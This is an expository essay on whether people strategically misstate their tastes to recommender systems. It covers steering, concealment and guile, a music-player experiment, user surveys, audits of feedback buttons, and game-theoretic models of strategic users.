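# Whether people misstate their preferences to recommender systems, and whether brain-computer interfaces would change that

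## What would it mean to deceive a system that learns what you like?

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person by predicting what that person will like or use. Music services, video sites, online shops and social media feeds all rely on such software, which learns from what people play, skip, rate, buy or linger over. Engineers have usually taken this behaviour at face value. One defence of the practice is that ordinary people are not trying to deceive anyone when they express a taste for a song or a pair of shoes. This defence may matter more if brain-computer interfaces come to supply evidence of what people want. These devices record brain activity for use by a computer, stimulate the brain, or do both, and a person may have less control over a brain recording than over a button.

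### From signals to predictions

A signal is anything a system takes as evidence of a preference. *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, 2020) distinguishes implicit signals, which a service collects passively by recording clicks, hovering and scrolling, from explicit signals, which people give on purpose, such as star ratings. Dwell time, which is how long a person stays with an item before moving on, is also an implicit signal, and a thumbs-up is an explicit one.

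Collaborative filtering uses signals such as likes to predict a person's taste from the tastes of people with similar histories. Suppose a listener, Nora, has liked two punk songs. Omar liked the same two and also a third, which Nora has never heard. Priya disliked both of Nora's songs and prefers piano ballads. The system gives Omar's history more weight than Priya's and offers Nora the third song, without needing any information about genre.

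When there are millions of listeners, a common method is to give each listener and each song a position in the same abstract space. Each position is a list of numbers that the software adjusts until they fit the recorded signals. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a research agenda from Google, uses this as its basic model. A listener's affinity for a song is a measure of how well their positions match, such as the dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The system recommends the song with the highest affinity. With two coordinates, Nora might be at (0.9, 0.1) and the third punk song at (0.8, 0.2), so her affinity for it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Her affinity for a piano ballad at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.18, so the system recommends the punk song.

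Her response then moves her position. A like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0. A standard updating rule multiplies the song's coordinates by the gap between her response and the prediction, and by a step size, then adds the result to Nora's coordinates. If she dislikes the song, the gap is −0.74. With a step size of one half, Nora moves to about (0.60, 0.03), and her predicted liking for a different punk song at (0.9, 0.1) falls from 0.82 to 0.55. A like would have raised it to 0.92. Real systems use many more coordinates and can separate finer tastes once they have enough signals, but a response to one song still changes the predictions for similar songs.

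The signal is only evidence of Nora's preference, and the two can diverge even when she isn't trying to deceive the system. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, calls this the inversion problem and lists habit, fatigue and other cognitive limits, context, and strategic choice among its causes. Its example is a smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers that the user prefers them, when the user might rather eat something healthier. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go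 further and challenge the dominant account, on which recommender systems estimate people's preferences and benefit people by satisfying them. There may also not always be a settled preference to estimate.

The Doritos eater sends a misleading signal but is not being deceitful, because they are not thinking about the pantry's software when they eat. Deceit requires strategic behaviour, which means changing one's signals because of what the system will do with them.

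### One song, four kinds of behaviour

Suppose the third song comes on and Nora dislikes it. She loves punk, but this track grates on her.

A user who presses thumbs-down simply because she dislikes an item is behaving naturally, with no thought of what the system will infer. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this the naive policy. Given an item Z, a naive user picks the behaviour B with the highest immediate payoff U(Z, B). A strategic user picks a way of responding that maximises the expected sum of payoffs over T rounds, U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T), because she believes each response affects which items come later. When T = 1 the two policies are the same, since there are no later items to influence. The strategic policy depends on what the user believes about the algorithm, and that belief can be quite wrong.

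Steering means changing the signals you give a system so that its later recommendations suit you better. Nora presses thumbs-up on the punk song she dislikes because a thumbs-down would lead the system to recommend fewer punk songs. One person Cen and colleagues surveyed reported doing this with a Blink-182 song because they hated the song but loved punk.

A person conceals something about themselves by withholding signals that the system could learn it from. Nora does not want the system to record a taste for punk, so she plays the song in a private session and presses no feedback buttons, which tells the system nothing false.

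If Nora earned a share of the song's royalties, she might press thumbs-up and leave the track on repeat, hoping the service would recommend it to strangers who would enjoy something else more. This would be guile, which means misstating a preference to gain at the expense of the system's owner or other people.

Steering and cheating differ in Nora's purpose, but she presses the same thumbs-up for both, so a log that records only the press cannot distinguish them. The questionnaire behind *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) therefore asks people whether they have ever interacted with an item to make it appear in their own future recommendations, and has a separate section on other people's recommendations.

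The word "manipulate" blurs this difference. When Nora steers, her thumbs-up misreports her reaction to the song but accurately reports what she wants to hear next. She manipulates the system if the word means sending a signal that doesn't match her reaction, but not if it means leading the system to a wrong conclusion about her taste. The forecast for other punk songs ends up at 0.92 instead of 0.55, and she does love punk. Researchers disagree about much the same case. Cen and colleagues count it as strategic. Boutilier and colleagues describe a listener who picks a track she does not prefer in order to hear more of the artist. They class this as mere planning if she believes that the system's policy is fixed or serves her interests. They would call it strategic if she thought the service was promoting content regardless of her interests and acted to stop it. We therefore can't infer much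 about deceit from a finding that many users "manipulate" their recommendations until we know which sense the researchers meant.

Steering can still do harm. In collaborative filtering, Nora's thumbs-up also counts as evidence about what Omar and everyone else whose history resembles hers will like, so it may lead the system to recommend them a poor song. She isn't trying to profit from this side effect.

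The term "guile" comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. In *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993), he proposes that economic agents are opportunistic, or "self-interest seeking with guile". People can be self-interested and still be candid. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) quotes his earlier description of a world without opportunism, in which "initial positions will be fully and candidly disclosed upon inquiry". A merely self-interested house seller drives a hard bargain but answers truthfully when the buyer asks about the roof.

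Williamson defines opportunism broadly. It includes lying, cheating and stealing, but also failing to tell the whole truth, and keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit. Some concealment would therefore count. Guile, as defined above, is narrower because it requires both a misstatement and someone at whose expense the person gains. Williamson also writes that most economic agents go about their business with little or no thought of opportunism most of the time, and that safeguards exist partly to protect a well-socialised majority from a determined minority. His theory is thus compatible with a good deal of honesty among ordinary listeners.

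### Three versions of the claim

The claim that people do not try to deceive recommender systems has three versions, which differ in strength. In the inattention version, people do not think about the system at all. In the cooperation version, they think about it, but only to help it learn their preferences more accurately. In the honesty version, they would not deceive it even if they would benefit.

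Different evidence bears on each claim. Steering refutes inattention but is compatible with cooperation. Concealment counts against cooperation, since someone who listens in a private session wants the service to know less, but it doesn't count against honesty. Even if people are inattentive, that doesn't support honesty. Nora may have ignored the system only because she had nothing at stake, and may start to take an interest when the royalties arrive. Honesty is a claim about how people behave when they are tempted, so it can't be confirmed by watching people who face no temptation.

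Boutilier and colleagues come close to assuming that users are inattentive. They expect users mostly to choose whatever they prefer at the moment, with some random noise, and think strategic behaviour will be limited if it exists at all. They suggest that any such behaviour will often promote favourite artists or other providers and so be "somewhat 'cooperative'". It does help the artist, but strangers who are recommended the song as a result might not consider it cooperative.

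Inattention also underlies the engineering assumption that a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this assumption exogeneity. It can be written P(B | Z, A) = P(B | Z), where B is the reaction, Z is the item and A is the algorithm. When somebody skips a video on YouTube, the platform can attribute the skip to the video, assuming the person would have skipped it whichever algorithm had selected it. Engineers can then use data gathered under one algorithm to train or judge another. If Nora chooses her likes to suit today's algorithm, they are a poor guide to what she would do under tomorrow's. A music-player experiment has since tested whether listeners adapt in this way.

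Exogeneity is slightly weaker than inattention, because it requires only that a person's reactions not vary with the algorithm. A listener who gives every punk song a thumbs-up on every service, whatever she thinks of the song, satisfies it, even though her thumbs-ups misreport what she thinks of particular songs. To infer tastes from reactions, engineers must also assume that engagement shows how much a person values an item. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) says platforms often make this assumption, and gives a counterexample in which a listener skips a "guilty pleasure" song that she likes because she fears the service will recommend too many similar ones.

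Still, there are decent reasons to expect people to behave naturally. The stakes are usually small, since a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of Nora's time, or less if she skips it. Strategy also takes effort, and people put little effort into recommender systems. Schnabel and colleagues report that users in most cases skip or ignore the questionnaires and settings for stating their interests. In their own study, 23 people from a large software company rated their willingness to put in effort so that a site could learn their preferences faster at an average of 3.31 out of 5. This moderate willingness to help the system, from a small and technically minded group, suggests that few people would bother with elaborate deceit when they have little to gain, although the study did not ask about deceit.

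Users' ignorance of the algorithm protects a recommender less than it seems to. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to show "extreme bounded rationality", meaning a very limited grasp of how the whole system of users, creators and software will respond. Although fooling the recommender in a precise way would require detailed knowledge of how signals change its predictions, users can steer it with just the rule of thumb that likes bring more of the same, which is correct in the example above.

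Shared interest is the best reason, because it applies even to people who understand the system well. Nora wants good songs and the service wants her to keep listening, so lying about her taste would mostly spoil her own recommendations. But this argument holds only if her signals affect nothing except those recommendations, and it fails because they also affect royalties.

### Why economists expect misstatement

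Economists who design auctions and voting rules start from the opposite assumption. They study mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reports into an outcome and payments, which may be zero. In the classical theory, as Boutilier and colleagues summarise it, the designer doesn't know the participants' preferences but wants the outcome that is best for the group by some standard. A participant may misstate her preferences to get an outcome she likes better, often leaving the others worse off. A mechanism is incentive compatible when nobody gains by doing this.

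Suppose three flatmates must agree on the volume of a shared speaker, from 0 to 10. Nora wants 6, and the others want 3 and 5. If they set the volume to the average of their requests, honest requests give about 4.7, but Nora can get exactly 6 by asking for 10. If they use the median request instead, the volume is 5 whether she asks for 6 or 10. She can change it only by asking for less than 5, which moves it further from what she wants. Similarly, the flatmate who wants 3 can only raise the volume, and the one who wants 5 already has it. Because no one can gain by misstating their preference, the median rule is incentive compatible, unlike the average.

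The median works because each flatmate has one ideal volume and likes other volumes less the further they are from it. Stanford's *Aggregation* treats such preferences, called single-peaked, as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from three or more options, where any option can win and voters may rank them in any order. It shows that under every such rule, some voter can sometimes do better by misstating their ranking, unless the rule always picks the same voter's favourite. If people take such gains when they find them, as is usually assumed, we should expect misstatement.

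That assumption is partly a precaution, since a rule that makes honesty the best policy also works for people who would have been honest anyway. Williamson reasons similarly about contracts. If the parties could trust each other's promises to disclose everything relevant and cooperate, a general clause stating those promises would cover every gap, and most complex contracting would disappear.

A recommender system fits the definition of a mechanism, though not neatly. Users seldom pay or receive money for their signals, and they report their tastes through likes, skips and dwell times rather than a complete list. Boutilier and colleagues consider such a list infeasible, because the catalogue is vast and people cannot reliably state their own preferences even in simple settings. A user can still do better by sending something other than her natural signal, as Nora does even without the royalties.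 If she honestly gives a thumbs-down to the song she dislikes, she misses punk songs she would have enjoyed, while a false thumbs-up brings her more of them. Misstating her preference helps her even though she and the service want the same thing, because a single thumb cannot express "more punk, but not this".

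## Do ordinary users change their behaviour to influence recommendations?

A false thumbs-up like Nora's makes sense only for a listener who thinks about what the software will do with it, and many listeners may never think about that. A streaming service can't easily tell from its own records whether they do, because the records show which songs a listener liked but not what she would have done if she had believed something different about the algorithm. Her behaviour also changes which songs come next, so two listeners soon face different choices. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues avoided both problems by playing everyone randomly chosen songs and varying only what people believed about the algorithm.

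### The music-player experiment

The researchers recruited 750 people from CloudResearch Connect, an online panel of paid study participants. They excluded 28 people who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average. Of the remaining 657, 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

Each participant had two five-minute sessions on a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting a song. The player picked songs at random from 196 hits in 16 genres, so nothing a participant did could affect which song came next.

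Before the first session, the researchers told half the participants that they were testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their preferences and then recommend songs for them to comment on. They told the other half that they wanted to learn what music the general population likes. The first session was a warm-up in which the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, they told some participants in each half that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to dwell time, and told the rest nothing new, which made six groups in total.

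Participants behaved differently depending on what they had been told. The songs and buttons were the same in all six groups, so someone behaving naturally would have done the same thing in each. In the second session, participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who had heard about dwell time. Compared with hearing nothing new, hearing about likes and dislikes raised this number by 2.9 songs, and hearing about dwell time lowered it by 3.0.

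The drop is more informative than the rise, because the instructions about dwell time did not mention likes. Participants seem to have inferred that the buttons now mattered less. If so, they must have assumed that the buttons mattered before anyone told them anything.

The promise of recommendations had a separate effect. Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, such as pausing or jumping ahead. They also spent less time on each song, with 20% averaging under ten seconds a song, compared with 11% of those who expected no recommendations. This roughly matches the strategic policy for someone with a longer horizon, who gives up some enjoyment now to give the algorithm more evidence.

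The results on dwell time were weaker. What people heard about the algorithm did not significantly affect their average dwell time or their number of fast skips. A strategic listener who knows that time counts might keep the same average but stay longer with songs she likes and leave the others sooner. The spread of dwell times did widen in the group that heard about dwell time and narrow in the group that heard about likes, but neither change was significant at the usual 0.05 level after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06 for both). People clearly adjusted their use of buttons, but it is uncertain whether they also adjusted their timing to suit what they had heard.

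### Were participants just trying to please the researchers?

People who are told that an algorithm tracks their likes might press "like" because they think the researchers want them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues reply that each participant heard only one version of the study's purpose and so was unlikely to guess what was being compared, yet the promise of recommendations changed behaviour on every measure. Participants clicked the pause and jump controls more, although no instructions mentioned them, and the dwell-time group pressed "like" less without being told to.

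They also argue that a wish to please would not produce different habits at different ages. Participants under 35 responded to the promise with 5.6 more fast skips, while older participants made 1.3 more and relied more on the buttons. Only the difference in fast skips was statistically significant, and the researchers moved their planned age cutoff from 25 to 35 after finding too few participants under 25. In another reply, they cite the narrower spread of dwell times in the likes group as a significant effect, which contradicts their own results section.

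The replies make it unlikely that participants were simply obeying, but they are weaker evidence of whether participants wanted to help the algorithm or the study. Those who expected recommendations had just heard that the researchers were testing software that would learn from them. A conscientious volunteer would give it plenty to learn from whether or not she cared about the songs it recommended. Nora would not have this motive at home, where there is no researcher to help.

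The experiment also doesn't show whether anybody misstated a preference. The researchers combined likes and dislikes, so the 11.7 measures how much feedback people gave, and all of it could have been sincere. Exogeneity, the assumption that reactions depend only on the item, still fails. Suppose a listener in the dwell-time group loved a song but didn't bother to press "like". She didn't lie, but an engineer who read the missing like as indifference would be wrong about her.

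The distributions give some idea of how many people changed their behaviour, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants used the like and dislike buttons at most once, whether or not they were promised recommendations. The promise mainly affected people who were already active, raising the share who used the buttons on more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%. Descriptions of the algorithm also affected inactive people. Only 4% of those told that likes counted used the buttons at most once, compared with 15% of those told nothing and 23% of those told about dwell time. So some people who seem too lazy to give feedback may doubt that the system uses it.

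The promise also had a larger effect on people who used music services more than once a week. It added 4.7 likes and dislikes for them, compared with 1.5 for everyone else, which fits the idea that people plan ahead when they expect to benefit.

### What people say they do

After listening, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted between sessions. The descriptions also affected those who said they hadn't. In that group, people who heard about likes gave about 2 more likes and dislikes, and people who heard about dwell time gave about 3 fewer. People may therefore adapt to an algorithm without noticing or remembering it, and surveys will miss some of this adaptation.

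Surveys can also overcount strategic behaviour. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and gave two examples of doing so. They counted an answer as strategic only if the person expected an effect on future recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it. By this rule, about 47% of the answers were strategic, 28% were not and 25% were unclear.

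These percentages are uncertain. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the same answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it labelled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. One standard deviation either side of the average runs from 28% to 66%, so the figure supports no estimate more precise than "around half". The examples in the question may also have suggested a few of the replies.

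The researchers also read the answers by hand and quote more than a dozen strategic ones. Nearly all describe steering. One person leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more of its genre. Another doesn't skip a mediocre song by a favourite artist. A third withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like, because they might like only that one song by the artist and don't want a feed full of similar ones. Several people try to keep other people's tastes from affecting their accounts, and one worries when a friend searches for music on their phone. Keeping other people's tastes out is strategic, but it makes the system's picture of the user more accurate.

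Concealment is rarer and harder to separate from steering. One participant uses a private browsing window to look something up without affecting their recommendations, which is also a form of steering. Another uses one for embarrassing searches, but says this is to avoid related advertisements afterwards, so even this case mixes concealment with steering.

None of the quoted answers clearly shows guile. The nearest comes from a YouTube user who clicks "like" on videos they dislike, clicks "dislike" on videos they like, and leaves videos playing in an empty room, in the hope that "the algorithm doesn't know exactly what I want". This person is trying to mislead the software, but they want less repetitive videos and don't describe gaining anything at the expense of YouTube or other viewers. The researchers chose which answers to quote and did not ask about cheating for profit, so the lack of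 a clear case here doesn't show that guile is rare.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed people about TikTok for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), partly to inform a game-theoretic model of users and platforms. They collected 100 complete responses in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60% of respondents said they did something to curate their feeds. The most common method was watching more of what they wanted to see, at 21%, and 17% gave explicit feedback such as likes and follows. One respondent took care to finish videos in the "correct" category even when a video was dull.

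They also asked what people would do if TikTok offered a private mode that recorded nothing, which helps to distinguish steering recommendations from concealing preferences. Fourteen people said they would change nothing because their recommendations would get worse, and another 45 said they would change nothing but gave no reason. Nine would watch things they currently avoid because they worry about clogging their feeds, and nine would explore more. These 18 have been holding back, at least in part, to protect their later recommendations. Ten would watch content they now avoid because they don't want to be associated with it, including videos they called embarrassing or risky. These ten come closest to concealing their preferences, and they are a minority of those who would change anything.

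The survey's sample of 100 people is small, although the authors call the survey large-scale. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The workers were also mostly white and older than TikTok's users in general, and they reported their own behaviour to researchers who had asked about it.

Later surveys give similar figures. In May 2025, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* asked 100 American members of Prolific, another paid panel, about recommendations on any platform. Sixty-eight said they had at some time interacted with an item to influence their recommendations, and 62 said they had avoided an item for the same reason. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users said they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to see more or less of something. About half of the TikTok users and 31% of the Netflix users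 also said they scrolled faster past unwanted items or changed how they treated other content.

These numbers may include true signals as well as false ones. Someone who loves a programme and gives it a thumbs-up to get more like it is using the button as Netflix presumably intends. If she wouldn't have pressed it otherwise, she is acting strategically, but her signal is true. False signals seem much less common. In the same study, 11% of TikTok users and 7% of Netflix users said they watched, listened to or liked things they didn't particularly like, to be polite or support the creator, and 4% on each platform said they clicked "like" because of social pressure.

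Liking a video to support its creator misstates a preference and may give strangers a worse recommendation, but it isn't steering, or quite guile, because the creator gets most of the benefit. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* found that 32 of its 100 respondents had tried to influence what other people saw, by interacting with items or by avoiding them. Of the 20 who had interacted with items for this purpose, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. Of the 20 who had avoided items, eight described trying to limit the spread of content they thought harmful. A few people coordinate such efforts, but these respondents mostly described acting on their own.

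### How people think the algorithm works

To steer their recommendations, users need some belief about how the system responds to their actions. Researchers call such informal beliefs, built up from experience, "folk theories", and most users have at least a rough one. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 90% of TikTok users and 93% of Netflix users thought the platform drew on their past interactions. Users are less sure about collaborative filtering, which uses one person's actions to choose recommendations for others. In the 2025 Prolific survey, 92 out of 100 people thought their actions affected their own recommendations, but 57 thought they affected other people's.

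Haupt and colleagues tested how people would use such theories. They asked respondents which videos they would watch if they wanted TikTok to show them more sport, but offered only videos on other subjects. Most chose beard-cutting and weight loss. To see less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of their explanations relied on ideas about what men and women watch, about 20% on other stereotypes, and only about 10% on similarity between the videos.

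This trick may well work on collaborative filtering if men who watch beard-cutting videos also watch sport. But the respondent's choice reflects a guess about which group the algorithm will put them in, so an engineer who takes it as evidence of an interest in grooming will misread it.

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of Chinese apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, which mixes posts and videos. They found that the usual division into explicit and implicit signals left out a large class of behaviour, which they call intentional implicit feedback. It covers ordinary actions, such as clicking or scrolling on, that a person performs partly to inform the algorithm. Twenty interviewees deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 started searches to change their feeds and 14 clicked on posts for the same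 purpose. One talked aloud, believing that the platform was listening.

The same action can have quite different meanings. One interviewee swiped past posts that bored her, a mild signal of her own taste, instead of marking them "Not interested", because she thought that if many people used the button, the posts might not reach those who needed them. Another suspected that the platform was showing her slightly less of an unwanted topic to test whether she noticed, and concluded that she had to keep giving feedback. That suspicion would lead her to complain more often than her dislike alone would.

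### Do the feedback buttons work?

Of the 34 people interviewed, 21 used "Not interested", making it the most popular form of explicit feedback. This is weak evidence about users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had used these apps for at least six months, and 25 of the 34 were aged 18 to 25. According to earlier research that Li and colleagues review, only a small percentage of users give explicit feedback, and those who do tend to be more expressive.

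Those who did press the button were often disappointed. One interviewee found that the app stopped showing closely related posts but still showed somewhat related ones, so she used the button less. She and another interviewee said it took several attempts to make a noticeable difference. A fan of one anime series moved on to another and searched for it, but kept seeing posts about the first. Three people switched off personalisation, some for privacy and some to avoid addiction, but all three switched it back on when the feed became dull.

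Researchers can check such complaints with a sock-puppet audit, in which scripts act as users while the researchers record what the platform recommends (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2023). Because the scripts have no moods or tastes, two of them can behave identically except that one presses a button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study of TikTok's controls, applied the method to the mobile app, whereas earlier audits had mostly used the website. It notes user reports that "Not interested" fails to stop more of the same content, some of it potentially damaging. It also warns that an audit may detect a change too small to match what users expect. A button could therefore have a measurable effect and still seem broken to the person pressing it.

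Likes appear to have more influence. *AutoLike* (2025) cites earlier work on data from real TikTok users, which found that the platform delivered personalised content 30% to 50% of the time and that liking and following led to the most personalisation. Results from scripts that simulate users are less dependable. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran older audits after three years and found that the situation had changed considerably. Small changes to the simulated user, such as a slightly different topic of interest, also changed the results. The researchers found signs in TikTok's data on their accounts that the recommender may have ignored explicit actions in some tests. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that a button does nothing, when the platform ignored only the script's use of it.

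People still try to steer their recommendations when the "Not interested" button seems weak. Several of Li's interviewees preferred swiping because it was quicker and, they thought, reasonably effective. If people respond to a poor button by swiping faster, their dwell time becomes strategic, and that is where engineers are most likely to assume behaviour is natural.

### Feeds that take instructions

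Buttons also don't let people say exactly what they mean. *PILOT* (2025), which concerns ways for people to create their own feeds, describes three kinds of control. Buttons on a post show that a person wants less of something but not why. Structured rules can capture the reason, but people have to turn an everyday wish into settings that a computer can carry out. Large language models let people state the wish in ordinary language, so Nora could ask for "more punk, but not this".

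Researchers have built such feeds on Bluesky, a social network. One system, *Bonsai* (2025), turns written goals into a procedure for finding, selecting and ranking posts. Its participants found natural language flexible and intuitive, but they thought of more varied requests than the system could meet. As *PILOT* notes, they also found that building a feed took more effort than using a familiar one. People who skip a settings page may well not bother to describe the feed they want either.

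Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found that users who do write instructions for their feeds often fail to foresee gaps and borderline cases. Someone who asks for news about her city may not have considered whether she wants crime reports. The researchers developed a system that interviews people about such cases before building their feed. In an online study, participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from descriptions they had written alone. Their unaided descriptions were inaccurate without being dishonest.

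Letting Nora say what she wants in plain language should reduce one kind of misstatement, the false likes she gives because she can't tell the platform directly. It gives her no new reason to disclose an embarrassing interest, and she can lie in a sentence as easily as with a thumbs-up. If the platform also keeps learning from her clicks and dwell times, she will still have reason to manage those.

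### Inattention, cooperation and honesty

The claim that users don't think about how their behaviour affects recommendations is wrong as a general description. The experiment is the best evidence against it because it measured behaviour and did not rely on memory. The surveys don't show how often people steer their recommendations, because many of the questions were about whether a person had ever done something. Someone who once liked a video to influence recommendations counts the same as someone who does it every evening. Most people may therefore steer occasionally, while most clicks are still natural.

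The cooperation version fits better because most of the steering that people describe would help a well-designed service give them what they want, even when it involves a false like. It doesn't fit people who hold back an interest so that the platform won't associate them with it, or the YouTube user who set out to confuse the algorithm. The same person may also cooperate about music but conceal a more private interest, so sorting people into cooperators and concealers may be a mistake.

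The honesty version is untested. No study here paid people to deceive, or let them profit in any other way at the expense of the platform or other users. In the music player, a false like could at most change the set of songs a listener got at the end. A proper test would pay some listeners according to what the algorithm recommended to strangers, as Nora's royalties would, and compare their likes with ratings they had given privately when those ratings had no consequences.

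## When is it in a user's interest to behave naturally?

Researchers have used game theory to work out when users benefit from misleading a recommender. Most of their models start with the simple case in which the user and the system both want good recommendations, so neither gains from a bad one. Even then, users can get better recommendations by sending false signals, usually because the system draws the wrong conclusions from true ones.

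### Enjoying this item or improving the next ones

In each round t, the system recommends an item Zₜ and the user responds with Bₜ. A natural user chooses the response that maximises U(Zₜ, Bₜ), her enjoyment of that item, while a strategic user maximises her expected total enjoyment over all T rounds. The two can choose differently because each recommendation depends on the user's earlier responses.

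Let F(B) be the enjoyment a user can expect from all later rounds if her first response is B. She should respond naturally unless another response would raise F by more than the enjoyment she would lose now by giving it. If her responses had no effect on later items, F would be the same for all of them and natural behaviour would always be best. It would also be best if the system learned so well from natural responses that no other response led to better items.

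Now suppose a cat video comes up that Nora would enjoy. Watching it is worth 3 to her and skipping it is worth 0. She will then see ten more videos. She tires of cats quickly, so each further cat video is worth only 1, while a video about anything else is worth 2. If she watches even one cat video, the system fills most of her feed with them.

| Nora's response | Enjoyment now | Next ten videos | Total |
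|---|---|---|---|
| Watches, crude system | 3 | 8 cat videos and 2 others: 8 + 4 = 12 | 15 |
| Skips, crude system | 0 | 1 cat video and 9 others: 1 + 18 = 19 | 19 |
| Watches, better system | 3 | 1 cat video and 9 others: 1 + 18 = 19 | 22 |

With the crude system, Nora should skip a video she wants to watch, because she gives up 3 now and gains 7 later. The gain averages 0.7 a video, so skipping is worthwhile only if she expects to watch at least five more videos. If she is about to close the app, she should watch the cat video.

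A better system would infer from one watched cat video that she likes them now and then. It would serve the mix she could previously get only by skipping, and watching would give her 22, more than she could get by misleading it. Neither system's aims conflict with hers. The crude one gives her a reason to misstate her taste only because it infers too much from one signal. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen and colleagues list this pattern, too much of one type of content after a single click, among the reasons people behave strategically.

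### Systems with too few categories

In their main example, Cen and colleagues consider a film service that sorts viewers using three ready-made models: a viewer who clicks only on horror films, one who clicks only on comedies, and one who clicks on both. After each response, the service applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that response, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. The horror-only model assigns zero probability to a click on a comedy, so a single such click rules it out permanently.

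A viewer might like 80% of a service's horror films and 10% of its comedies, all of them unusual. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service settles on the third model and half of its recommendations are comedies. She then likes about 45 of every hundred films it recommends. If she never clicks on a comedy, 99% of the recommendations are horror films, and she likes about 79 of every hundred. The service earns one unit per click, so it also earns more when she misleads it.

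The model includes a penalty for effort, which grows as the user moves further from her natural behaviour. She therefore behaves naturally if she would gain less from pretending than she would lose to the penalty. The model also assumes that she cares which recommendations she eventually gets, but not how soon she gets them. If so, a service can't remove her reason to pretend by waiting a few weeks before it uses new clicks.

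Her pretence may later cause the service to make a wrong prediction. Suppose it considers showing less content labelled toxic, which includes many of her favourite horror films. She has never clicked on comedies, so the service predicts that the change will lose clicks. In fact, she would start clicking on the comedies she had been avoiding, and clicks could rise. Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can be large even when the new algorithm is very similar to the old one. They prove only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

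Adding more categories can backfire. The viewer gets good recommendations because the service mistakes her for a horror fan. If engineers add a fourth model that fits her pretended behaviour more closely but recommends films she dislikes, she has to behave even less naturally to keep getting good recommendations, and the service may lose clicks. The new model removes her reason to pretend only if it fits how she would behave naturally, which engineers can't easily check because she has already adjusted the clicks they see.

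### Why minority users play up their differences

A system interprets each person's signals in the light of other people's, so the best signal to send depends on what everyone else does. Haupt and colleagues capture this in a signalling model, a game in which people with private information reveal some of it through their actions. It has three phases:

1. The system commits to a policy, a rule that fixes which type of content it will recommend after any history of consumption. Users know the rule.
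2. In a learning phase, which engineers call the cold start, the system shows each new user random items. Consuming an item she likes is worth 1, consuming one she dislikes is worth −1, and ignoring an item is worth 0.
3. The system counts how much of each type she consumed and makes its recommendations.

Both sides value only the user's enjoyment over the last two phases, so they have no conflict of interest.

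The main example has two groups of users and three types of content. In musical terms, suppose the majority are country fans and the minority are punk fans. Country fans like every country song, punk fans like 90% of punk songs, and neither group likes the other's favourite. Both groups like 90% of pop hits, the mainstream type. Recommendations count for twice as much as the learning phase. The system recommends punk to anyone who has played a punk song or has played neither country nor pop, and country to everyone else.

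Nora, a punk fan, is recommended country if she plays a pop hit and no punk in the learning phase. This could easily happen, because the phase offers each listener only about one song on average. If she plays whatever she likes, she can expect 0.6 units of enjoyment in the learning phase, with a 19% chance of being classified as a country fan. Punk recommendations are worth 1.8 to her and country ones nothing, so her expected total is 0.6 + 0.81 × 1.8, or about 2.05. If she skips the pop hits, she gets only 0.3 at first but is certain to get punk afterwards, for a slightly higher total of 2.1.

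Nora is therefore slightly better off skipping songs she likes. She would be better off playing them if recommendations counted less than about 1.7 times as much as the learning phase. A longer learning phase would also weaken her reason to skip them, because she would probably play some punk anyway.

Country fans and punk fans like pop hits equally, so when everyone behaves naturally, a recommender can't use pop hits to tell the two groups apart. It can infer that a listener who plays them is a country fan only because punk fans have stopped playing them.

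Haupt and colleagues say that minority users in this example would also consume items of their own type that they dislike, to look more typical. This doesn't follow from the policy. A listener who avoids country and pop will be recommended punk anyway, so she gains nothing by listening to punk she dislikes. Such exaggeration can help under other policies, such as one that recommends punk only to people who have played some. The example's formula also mistakenly makes the "minority" more than half of all users, but the argument for avoiding pop still holds for a group of about 45%.

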